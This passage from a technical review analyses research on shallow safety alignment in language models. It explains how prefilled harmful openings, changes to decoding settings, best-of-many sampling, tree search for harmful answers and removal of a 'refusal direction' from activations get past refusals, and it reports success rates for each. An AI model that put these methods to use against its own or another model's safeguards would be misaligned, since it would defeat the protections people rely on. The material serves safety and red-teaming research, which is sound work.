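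They then gave the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer. Without these tokens, the model had answered none of the instructions harmfully. It did so in 42.1 percent of cases when given five tokens, 51.5 percent when given ten and 57.0 percent when given forty. This model therefore continues a harmful opening harmfully about half the time, although it almost never produces such an opening itself.

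Safety training still has some effect on the continuation, because Llama recovered in 43 percent of cases even after forty harmful tokens. The openings came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards, so Llama might never have written them itself. Its own rare openings could lead to harm more often or less often.

Newer models recover less often from a prefilled opening. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, ran a prefilling test on four aligned models. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 23.0 percent of cases, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in 85.9 percent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 90.1 percent and Qwen-3-8B in 96.1 percent. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful response seemed to be below 3 in 100 for most of the plainly worded requests that Angell and colleagues tested. The two studies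 used different requests, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that harmful responses are improbable almost entirely because their openings are.

Further training can also remove safeguards, mainly by changing how the model begins its answers. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six updates, and its predictions changed most at the first few positions. They repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values and left later predictions nearly unconstrained. The final rate was 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty.

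### How few tokens a refusal needs

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how many tokens it takes to restore refusals. Their method, AlignBeam, mixes the next-token predictions of a small aligned model into those of a less safe model for the first few tokens, then lets the less safe model finish the answer alone. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the base model Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.5 percent without AlignBeam. Using the mixture only to pick candidate first tokens raised this to 30.4 percent, and three steps of mixing raised it to 92.7 percent. Going beyond six steps added about 4 percentage points on a pool of requests from AdvBench and a second test set.

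The small aligned model accounts for only part of AlignBeam's gain. AlignBeam also develops three candidate answers and uses a judge model to pick the safest. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the small aligned model with its own base model, roughly half of the gain remained. They also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so a response that opens with one counts as a refusal whatever follows.

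A refusing opening makes a harmless continuation likely in most of the models tested, but does not guarantee it. When Chawla and colleagues mixed six tokens, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, wrote a refusal and then answered the harmful request. They had to mix 20 tokens to suppress this.

The vocabulary of refusal is also small. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified the 50 tokens whose probability differed most in favor of an aligned Qwen2.5-7B over its base model when both predicted safe replies to harmful requests. The list includes "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising the scores of these tokens throughout the answer cut the attack success rate from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while raising 50 random tokens left it at 35.0 percent. Blocking the 50 tokens only increased the rate to 41.5 percent. This asymmetry suggests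 that the tokens are enough to produce a harmless answer, but that the model has other ways to avoid a harmful one. That is a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that safety depends strongly on these tokens.

### Why training leaves later tokens alone

Bach and colleagues put numbers on the difference between aligned and base models along an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they come apart:

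D(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

On the HEx-PHI instructions, the divergence between the next-token predictions of the aligned and base Llama 3.1 8B models started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 at later positions.

Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that training rarely tests what the model does after a harmful opening. People who write example answers for training do not write a harmful first half and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it samples itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever samples a harmful opening.

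Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training updates work. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of text it has begun. In its idealized form, the probability of the next token in a training answer approaches 1 as the answer gets longer. Training on an example answer minimizes −log p for each token, where p is the token's probability, and the push on that token's score is 1 − p. A refusal's first token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a push of 0.99, while a later token that the base model already predicts with a probability of 0.99, given the refusal so far, gets a push of 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that under the idealized condition, and with small enough updates, training changes the early predictions and leaves the late ones close to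 the base model's.

Real models only loosely meet the condition that later tokens have probabilities close to 1. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off at what they describe as around 0.5, which still leaves a push of 0.5. This can explain why the training signal is weaker at later positions, but hardly why it would be missing. The absence of harmful openings from the training data seems to be the more important cause, and that explanation doesn't require probabilities close to 1.

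Bach and colleagues also blame a fading training signal, and they look for evidence of it in "base-favored tokens", which the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does. After harmful openings, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and about 35 from the sixteenth on. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. If these tokens marked unfinished training, they should become more common later in the answer. Their count falls instead, so it looks more like another measure of how much the two models differ.

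### Exits further into the answer

If training data cause the problem, different data should reduce it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. Half of the times an example was drawn for training, the refusal came immediately; the other times, it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to keep it helpful. In the prefilling test with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42 to 57 percent of cases before the new training and in 2.8 to 4.5 percent after it. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general requests fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

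At any single position, such training removes the harmful continuation by adding exits from it, because the next-token probabilities add up to 1 and any probability a harmful token loses goes to other tokens. Over a whole answer, the difference between removing the continuation and adding exits depends on how far into the answer the exits extend. A model that leaves the harmful path with a probability of 0.05 at every token has a 0.6 percent chance of still being on it after 100 tokens. If the exits end there, an answer that is still harmful at that point will probably stay harmful to the end.

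In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how far into a harmful answer models can still refuse. They started models off with up to thousands of tokens of harmful text and checked whether a refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary aligned Gemma-2-9B refused in 0 to 1.3 percent of cases, depending on the test set, while a version trained to refuse mid-answer did so in 47 to 61 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused in fewer than 25 percent of cases after 100 harmful tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training models to refuse mid-answer "merely pushes the failure point deeper". That seems too harsh for the Gemma result, since the specially trained version still refused about half the time after 500 tokens, though it is fair to say that protection weakens with depth.

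Lyu and colleagues instead placed a harmful passage in the middle of a refusal and let the model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of harmful results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training, with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
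|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after harm inside a refusal | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The second row uses Qi and colleagues' remedy with harmful openings of 50 tokens. It works well on short harmful openings, less well on longer ones, and worst when the harm comes after a refusal has begun. The model learned to exit harmful passages mainly in situations like those it trained on. These percentages all assume the harmful passage is already there, though a model would rarely write one by itself after starting to refuse. They measure how likely a harmful continuation is, but not how often one would begin.

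*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the clearest sign that safety training can make the continuation of a harmful answer less likely, as well as its opening. The paper measures how much safety training lowers the log probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 under weaker training and 9.0 under a staged training schedule. With natural logarithms, the typical token became about 27 times less likely under the weaker training and about 8,000 times less likely under the staged schedule. Even the weaker training therefore affected tokens well beyond the opening. However, the 200 answers resemble the ones that training penalized, so differently worded harmful answers may have lost less probability.

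Bach and colleagues used completion training to suppress tokens favored by the base model after harmful openings. This reduced the rate of harmful continuations from 90.1 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only from 85.9 to 44.3 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed for either model.

Models also seem to retain information about harmfulness that they don't use while continuing a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. A simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5 percent accuracy using the model's internal activations at that marker. Inserting the marker also brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95 percent, even after 500 harmful tokens. Refusal in these models is tied to the start of a turn, so the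 same harmful text is likely to be followed by more harmful text if the answer continues, but by a refusal if a new turn begins.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model's first tokens begin a chain of thought, which comes before the answer that the user sees. The model can still reach a refusal much later, so its first tokens might not determine whether it refuses.

In some of these models, harmful outputs usually start with a likely token. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied two models that had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. The great majority of their outputs, including those that end in a refusal, start with words like "Okay" or "Alright". Harmful outputs are also common in both models. The 7B model answered 49.2 percent of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully, and the 8B model 37.4 percent.

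The first token still influences the outcome. When Yang, Yu and colleagues replaced it with a single safety-related token, the rates fell to 20.1 and 4.5 percent. Phrases of up to eight tokens did little better and often worse. A specially trained token in the same place lowered the rates to 4.8 and 2.2 percent, but a token trained the same way and placed before the user's prompt gave 64.9 and 41.9 percent. The trained first token also raised the 7B model's score for wrongly refusing harmless requests from 13.2 to 37.2 percent.

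If refusals and harmful answers both begin with "Okay", they must separate later. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for where this happens in four open models by generating five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain of thought varied much less in how far they complied than answers that shared only the prompt. Much of the decision to comply or refuse therefore happens during the reasoning.

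They then cut chains of thought after each sentence and had the model continue from each cut ten times. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. For one request, they tried five first sentences that all began with "Okay, so" and meant nearly the same thing, but the average compliance scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome emerged more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about written safety rules.

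The distilled model thus still settles early on refusing or complying, a few words later than an ordinary chat model, while GPT-OSS-20B settles over a longer stretch. Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that these two models differ in size as well as in training. They also chose prompts that the models often refused and often complied with, because they could see the outcome change only on such prompts. The tail matters for requests that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000, and those may behave differently.

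Once a model has written its reasoning, that reasoning helps keep its decision from changing. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the internal activations of the same distilled 8B model toward compliance. This reversed 39 percent of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought, 70 percent when they deleted it, and 94 percent when the model wrote a new one under the same push. The new chains of thought retained 48 percent of the effect after the push ended. A chain of thought therefore acts like a long opening that makes one kind of answer likely before the answer starts.

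Reasoning does not reliably prevent a harmful output once the response has a harmful opening. Bach and colleagues began Qwen-3-8B's responses to 384 requests with harmful openings. The model explicitly deliberated about safety in 145 of the responses, but 136 of those were still harmful. After their completion training, 231 responses contained such deliberation, and only 35 of those were harmful.

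Safety instructions also have their largest effect early in a reasoning model's response. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took harmful answers from Qwen3-0.6B and measured how adding a safety instruction to the prompt changed the same model's predictions. The difference peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was largest at words such as "Sure" and "Here" and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer.

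*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately uses this concentration by training a model to write an explicit decision line before each reply. In tests on 104 harmful requests, the line controlled the reply that followed. The method therefore still depends on a few early tokens, but they are in a line that developers can read and train.

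## What changing the decoding settings reveals

Decoding settings change how often a model's unlikely tokens come up without changing the model, so varying them is a simple way to test where harmful answers lie. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from the less likely tokens to the most likely one. If harmful answers then become rarer, they depended on unlikely tokens, but if they become more common, they were already among the model's likely outputs.

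### What temperature does to a two-way choice

A temperature of T divides every token's score by T before the softmax. The effect is the same as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Suppose that a model has only two possible first tokens, one that starts to comply, with probability p, and one that starts to refuse. The rescaling cancels out of their ratio, which leaves a simple rule for the odds of complying:

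odds at temperature T = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/T)

A compliant opening with a probability of 0.001 has odds of 1 to 999. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which lowers the probability to about 0.000001. A temperature of 2 takes their square root, which raises it to about 0.03.

If the compliant opening has a probability of 0.6, the effect reverses. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability to 0.69, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.55, and greedy decoding always produces the compliant opening. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces harmful output only when that output was already the less likely outcome.

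The rule applies to individual tokens, so it can mislead when applied to kinds of answers. Suppose refusals can start with any of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, and the one compliant token has a probability of 0.4. Refusals are more likely overall, but the compliant token is the most likely single token. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 therefore raises the probability of complying from 0.4 to 0.57. Such cases should be uncommon in models that start nearly all their refusals with the same few words.

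Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely, because most tokens in a real vocabulary make no sense as the start of an answer. Suppose the refusing token has a probability of 0.998, the compliant token has 0.001, and 100,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the irrelevant tokens have a combined probability of 0.91. The compliant token's probability only triples, to 0.003, whereas it would rise thirtyfold without the irrelevant tokens. Every later token runs the same risk of being nonsense, so raising the temperature should increase minority harm up to a point and then make the text incoherent.

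### From 0 to more than 95 percent

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues tried 49 decoding settings on 11 openly available models and reported attack success rates that rose from 0 to more than 95 percent. That increase combines the effects of changing the decoding settings, keeping the worst of many answers, and removing the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message).

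Keeping only the worst answer across settings can greatly increase the measured rate of harmful answers even if the settings make no difference. If a model answers a request harmfully 5 percent of the time under every setting, sampling one answer from each of 49 settings will produce at least one harmful answer 92 percent of the time.

Changing the system prompt can increase an attack's success rate more than raising the temperature does. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept decoding greedy and changed only the system prompt, using short personality descriptions unrelated to safety. One of these descriptions raised a known attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2 to 58 percent of requests. With the original configuration, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the same attack's success rate from 2 to 20 percent.

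These figures come from 50 requests, so 2 percent is a single request. Other combinations behaved differently; for example, a second attack on the same model showed no clear trend with temperature. Changing the system prompt could also make an attack less successful, as when one attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54 to 2 percent. Without an attack, none of the seven models gave a harmful answer under any of the system prompts. Still, the Llama-2 result shows that the effect of changing the prompt and decoding together can't be treated as a measurement of the tail.

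### Changing one setting at a time

Hajra and colleagues varied the settings separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 100 requests from each of four test sets. They first increased the number of answers per request, with a temperature of 1 and no truncation. Then they fixed that number at 64 and varied either the temperature or the top-p threshold. The attack success rate rose as each of the three settings increased.

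Lower temperatures and stricter truncation removed harmful answers, so for many requests the harm must have depended on relatively unlikely tokens. The rise with the number of answers is less informative because it was bound to happen.

They also counted successes for four models at three sample sizes, again at a temperature of 1 without truncation. The table gives averages over the four test sets.

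| Model | 16 answers | 64 answers | 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 43% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67% | 87% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 74% | 99% |

The growth of these rates shows that harmful mass varies widely between requests. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 49 percent of requests in 16 tries and to 75 percent in 64 tries. If every request had the same harmful mass, the 16-try result would put it at about 4 percent, and the 64-try rate would be 93 percent. Some requests must therefore have a harmful mass well above 4 percent and others well below it.

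The absolute rates are less trustworthy than the trends. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each plain request from Qwen2.5-7B and found harmful answers for 17 percent of requests, while Hajra and colleagues report 87 percent with only 64 answers. The requests differ, but a gap this large suggests that the judges also applied different standards for harm. The trends could hold even if a judge was lenient, but a claim that nearly every request has a harmful answer within 1,024 samples might not.

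Hajra and colleagues also tested whether harmful answers can be distinguished early in generation. Their sampling method starts 1,024 answers, repeatedly discards those that resemble others or have low length-normalized probability, and finishes only 64. It doesn't use a judge to identify harmful answers, yet the 64 finished answers reached at least 97 percent of the success rate of 1,024 complete ones. Refusals resemble one another, so selecting for variety removes most of them, and the unfinished answers that remain evidently already differ in kind from refusals.

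### Where heating stops working

Beyer and colleagues found the turning point that the calculation predicts. Without attacking the prompt, they drew 1,000 answers per request from Llama-3.1-8B at a range of temperatures. The attack success rate peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it, as the text became incoherent. At lower temperatures, the answers more often followed rigid refusal patterns.

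Adding randomness only to the first token drew out harmful answers much more effectively than raising the temperature for the whole answer. Beyer and colleagues searched automatically for prompt additions that would spread out the model's first-token distribution without changing later tokens. With these additions, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 84 percent of requests when sampled 50 times per request. With the unmodified prompts, the figure was 46 percent with 50 answers and 65 percent with 1,000. The additions change the prompt and may affect more than the first token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of first-token randomness. The result still fits the pattern of an unlikely opening followed by a likely continuation, because a high temperature after the opening mostly damages the text.

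Their study of prompt attacks points to the same fork. They ran five methods that automatically revise a prompt to get past safety training, on four models and 100 requests, and scored the answers at every step. The scores fell into rough groups: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and answers that were truly harmful. It helps to split the harmful mass accordingly:

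harmful mass = P(no refusal) × P(harmful, given no refusal)

The most effective of the five methods made refusals rarer but left the harmfulness of the other answers almost unchanged. It shifted probability away from refusals at the opening of the response, roughly the reverse of what safety training does.

Most of the other methods hardly improved on the prompt they started from. Beyer and colleagues suspect that such attacks succeed largely because they sample another answer each time they revise the prompt. One method had little room to improve because it started from templates that already worked well on two of the models.

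Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, approached the matter from the cost of an attack. Across seven models, they counted the queries an attacker needed as they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, separately, the top-p threshold from 0.95 to 0.5. Both changes increased the number. They explain this with a bound from information theory:

queries needed ≥ log₂(1 / tolerated failure probability) / I

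Here I is the number of bits that one reply reveals about whether the attack will succeed. Less varied replies reveal less, so an attacker who revises each query based on the last reply needs more queries. The reported counts are averages over the seven models, so lowering the temperature may still have made harm more likely for some models or requests.

### Why top-k reaches answers that top-p removes

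Sampling finds harmful answers in proportion to their probability. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri et al., 2025) instead defines a search problem, the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt and a decoding method, the task is to find a harmful answer whose sequence probability exceeds a threshold, or to establish that there is none.

Because sequence probability shrinks with length, Lin and colleagues tie the threshold to typical answers:

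threshold for n tokens = ε × average probability of the first n tokens of an answer

They estimate the average from the model's answers to harmless requests. With ε = 1, a harmful answer has to be at least as probable as an average harmless answer of the same length. With ε = 1/10,000, it can be up to 10,000 times less probable.

The search program, BOA, first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible answers, prioritizing branches that a judge model rates as promising. It had up to ten minutes for each of 128 harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B under its default settings, BOA found harmful answers to 12.5 percent of requests at ε = 1, 24.2 percent at ε = 1/10,000 and 31.3 percent at ε = 1/100,000,000.

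Lin and colleagues take the increase as evidence that many harmful answers lie in regions of low probability. But even at the starting threshold, this aligned model had a harmful answer to one request in eight that was at least as probable as an average harmless answer to a harmless request. Relaxing the threshold by a factor of 100 million raised the share to only about one in three.

The true shares may be higher, because BOA often ran out of time. At ε = 1/10,000, about 70 percent of the searches on Llama-3.1-8B hit the time limit. BOA searched every answer above the threshold for only about 6 percent of requests, so it can rule out a harmful answer above the threshold only for those requests.

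Lin and colleagues describe ε = 1/10,000 as corresponding to harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations. But the threshold applies to exact texts, and an exact text of 200 tokens will practically never appear twice. Their description therefore assumes that harmful answers come in about as many versions as harmless ones. If they do, and each harmful version is 10,000 times less probable than a harmless one, the total probability of harmful answers is about 1 in 10,000. If there is only one such harmful text, users will practically never see it.

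The choice of truncation rule mattered much more than the threshold. With top-k sampling, BOA found harmful answers to more than 90 percent of requests for every k that Lin and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B. When a model assigns nearly all the probability to a refusal, top-p can remove every other option, whereas top-k keeps improbable tokens that may start a compliant answer.

However, top-k exposes nothing that plain sampling doesn't. A compliant token with a probability of 0.001 still has a probability of about 0.001 after top-k removes the tokens below it. The figure of more than 90 percent means that BOA could find a path, but a user who sampled from the same model might still see a refusal 999 times in 1,000. The threshold for harmful answers probably moved as well. Lin and colleagues define it for each decoding method, and if top-k makes ordinary answers more varied, it lowers their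 average probability and therefore the threshold.

Keeping unlikely tokens also adds little risk when they mostly lead to harmless answers, as in one model that Lin and colleagues tested. The model had undergone latent adversarial training, a form of safety training that works on a model's internal activations. BOA found no harmful answers under default settings and found them for only 2.3 percent of requests with top-k.

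They also found that for 30 of the 128 requests, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safe only under its default settings. They think this supports Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that safety training overfits to the default decoding settings. A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that the default combines a temperature of 0.6 with top-p truncation, which removes many unlikely openings, while most of the alternatives keep more of them. A model could show this pattern even if its training had nothing to do with decoding.

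### The typical answer and the worst of many

These results seem to conflict with a common finding that decoding settings hardly affect aligned models. Yang and colleagues attribute that finding to the models' low branching factor, which leaves few plausible tokens to choose between. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changing the decoding settings usually moved the performance of aligned models by less than 10 percent, compared with up to 31 percent for base models.

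*The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 200 questions. At a temperature of 1, all ten answers were near-duplicates for 28.5 percent of the questions. With top-p truncation or a lower temperature, the share was between 30.0 and 33.5 percent. The paper concludes that alternative decoding cannot undo the sameness of aligned models' answers. But every alternative it tried makes sampling more restrictive, so none could be expected to add variety.

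The findings are compatible because a knowledge test measures the typical answer, while most attack studies measure the worst of many. In the two-way example where a compliant opening has probability 0.001, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the share of refusals from 99.9 to 97 percent, so the model seems insensitive to temperature. But the chance of at least one compliant answer in 64 tries rises from 6 to 86 percent.

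This change barely affects the branching factor, which rises from about 1.01 to 1.15 at that first token. Yang and colleagues also calculated it after top-p truncation at 0.9, which would remove the compliant token and give a value of exactly 1 at both temperatures. We can therefore infer a good deal about typical answers from a low branching factor, but almost nothing about whether one answer in a thousand is harmful.

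Beyer and colleagues report a real case of the same split. They attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that Qi and colleagues had trained to refuse partway through harmful answers. With one answer per request, the attack succeeded on 1 to 4 percent of requests, depending on what it optimized for, and with 50 answers it succeeded on 52 to 55 percent.

### When temperature matters little

Temperature can have little effect on responses, even to harmful requests. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, gave nine models 989 prompts about financial misconduct at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the models already gave harmful answers to between 53 and 92 percent of the prompts. Raising the temperature to 1 changed no model's rate by more than 3.4 percentage points. The rate rose for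 eight models and fell for Qwen3-8B, from 86.7 to 84.2 percent.

Dimino and colleagues conclude that more random decoding increases the success of attacks, but for about half of the models the change is no larger than the sampling error expected with 989 prompts. The high starting success rates suggest a better interpretation, that two opposing effects largely cancel out. The prompts present misconduct as ordinary professional work, and most of the models comply with most of them. Where a model usually complies, a higher temperature can only make harm less likely, but it makes compliance more likely on prompts the model usually refuses.

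Such opposing movements can cancel out in an average. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, sampling five answers per request at each temperature. Each answer was labeled a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. Yet average compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, where it was 3.0 percent.

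Greedy answers should never vary, so part of the baseline comes from rounding differences in the hardware and from inconsistent judging. Larsen suggests that compliance fell because hot sampling produces less coherent answers. Majority harm may be another cause. The test set includes 112 requests about copyrighted text, which drew full compliance 45.9 percent of the time. That would account for nearly all of the 5.9 percent overall compliance that Larsen reports for Llama-3.1-8B. A higher temperature should reduce compliance with the copyright requests that a model usually grants, even if the text stays perfectly coherent.

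Incoherent text can also raise the measured rate of harm if a keyword judge counts it as a success. Park and colleagues compared two judges with three experts' labels for 100 answers. The keyword judge wrongly flagged 53.2 percent of the harmless answers, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8 percent. With a keyword judge, harm could therefore seem to keep increasing at temperatures far too high for the model to write usable sentences.

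## What the refusal direction shows

Some experiments alter the computation that produces the probabilities, which changing the decoding settings does not do. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across such a list, and activations can contain more or less of it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the averages. In each of 13 openly available chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one such direction that controls refusal. Removing it from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In Llama-3 8B, removing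 it reduced the share of harmful requests that got a stock refusal from 95 to 1 percent, and the share of answers that a classifier judged safe from 97 to 15 percent.

At least 14 percent of the altered model's answers were therefore neither stock refusals nor judged unsafe. Some were presumably evasive or useless. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which reviews such interventions, notes that on unmodified models, refusal rates based on keywords are within 5.5 percentage points of those from a GPT-4 judge. It suggests that large gaps may arise only after modification. The safety score is therefore the better guide to how often the altered model produces harmful answers.

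### Intact answers behind a decision

Removing a direction gives a model no new information, so if the altered model can explain how to run a fraud, it must have learned this earlier, and safety training must have left the knowledge in place. The intervention also hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless text, so it did not work by damaging the model generally. The natural reading is that aligned models keep their harmful answers intact and that a prior decision to refuse blocks them. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer.

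The experiment is much less informative about how probable those answers were before the intervention. One measure that Arditi and colleagues use for refusal helps explain why. It compares the probability of the first tokens that typically start a refusal with the probability of all others:

refusal log-odds = log [P(refusing first token) / P(any other first token)]

Suppose that every first token that doesn't start a refusal starts a compliant response. With natural logarithms, a model that complies once in 1,000 times has refusal log-odds of about 6.9, and one that complies once in 10 million times has about 16.1. If an intervention lowers both by 20, the first model will comply more than 99.999 percent of the time and the second about 98 percent. Both would then comply almost always, although the second originally complied 10,000 times less often than the first.

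Similarly, adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. This shows that the model can refuse them, but not that it was already likely to do so.

### The ratio between the two models

The altered model has its own output distribution. Its harmful mass is related to the original's by the importance-sampling ratio p(x)/q(x), the original model's probability for an answer divided by the altered model's:

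original harmful mass = altered harmful mass × average of p(x)/q(x) over the altered model's harmful answers

A rise in the altered harmful mass from near zero to 0.85 does not determine the average ratio, and without that ratio the original mass could be almost anything. The ratio for each answer is the product of a factor for the opening and a factor for the continuation.

Suppose the altered model starts to comply with probability 0.9 and then always gives a harmful answer, while the original starts to comply with probability 0.001. If the two behave identically after the opening, each harmful answer is 1/900 as likely under the original as under the altered model, and the original's total probability of a harmful answer is 0.001. But suppose the original also has a 10 percent chance of turning to harmless text at each of the next 100 tokens. Each harmful answer then becomes about 38,000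 times less likely under the original, and the total probability falls to about 3 in 100 million. The altered model is harmful 90 percent of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from its behavior alone whether the original makes a single decision at the start or has a long series of chances to stop.

The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so under plain sampling every possible text has some probability, including gibberish. Knowing that the harmful answers still have some probability therefore doesn't help determine whether they lie in the tail or the center.

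Evidence about the size of the ratio has to come from the original model. Some comes from the prefilling experiments, in which several aligned models usually continued a harmful opening with more harmful text. The rest comes from repeated sampling, where the harmful mass of Llama-3.1-8B seemed to lie between 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 100 for most plain requests. If removing the refusal direction raises it to about 0.85, as it did for the closely related Llama-3 8B, the average ratio is between about 1/8,500 and 1/28. The same kinds of answer would then be in the tail of the original model's distribution and in the center of the modified model's.

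Angell and colleagues found that suppressing the refusal direction more strongly made their unsafe variants more harmful but also moved them further from the original model, which made the estimates noisier.

Removing the direction can affect more than refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested seven chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Every model's score fell when they removed the direction derived from average activations, with Gemma 2 9B dropping from 61.1 to 52.8. When they instead found directions by optimization, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless requests, the drop was 40 percent smaller on average. The original direction evidently encodes something besides refusal, which is another reason to expect the altered model's harmful answers to differ from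 the original model's.

### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and left open what it represents. Later work has revised the claim that there is only one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone is the set of directions formed by adding a few basic ones in any non-negative proportions. Directions drawn from these cones could control refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) similarly describes refusal as a curved region containing many closely related directions.

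Many effective directions could still act on one mechanism. Even two directions at right angles can interact, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that met a stricter test, in which removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer examined, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original direction.

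This is good evidence that refusal has some redundancy, at least in that small model. It is weaker evidence about the number of separate mechanisms, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all the directions toward the same target answers. They produced those answers by intervening on the original direction, so the search may have favored variations on one behavior.

A model may also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is incomplete or when it can't do what the user asks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions are distinct.

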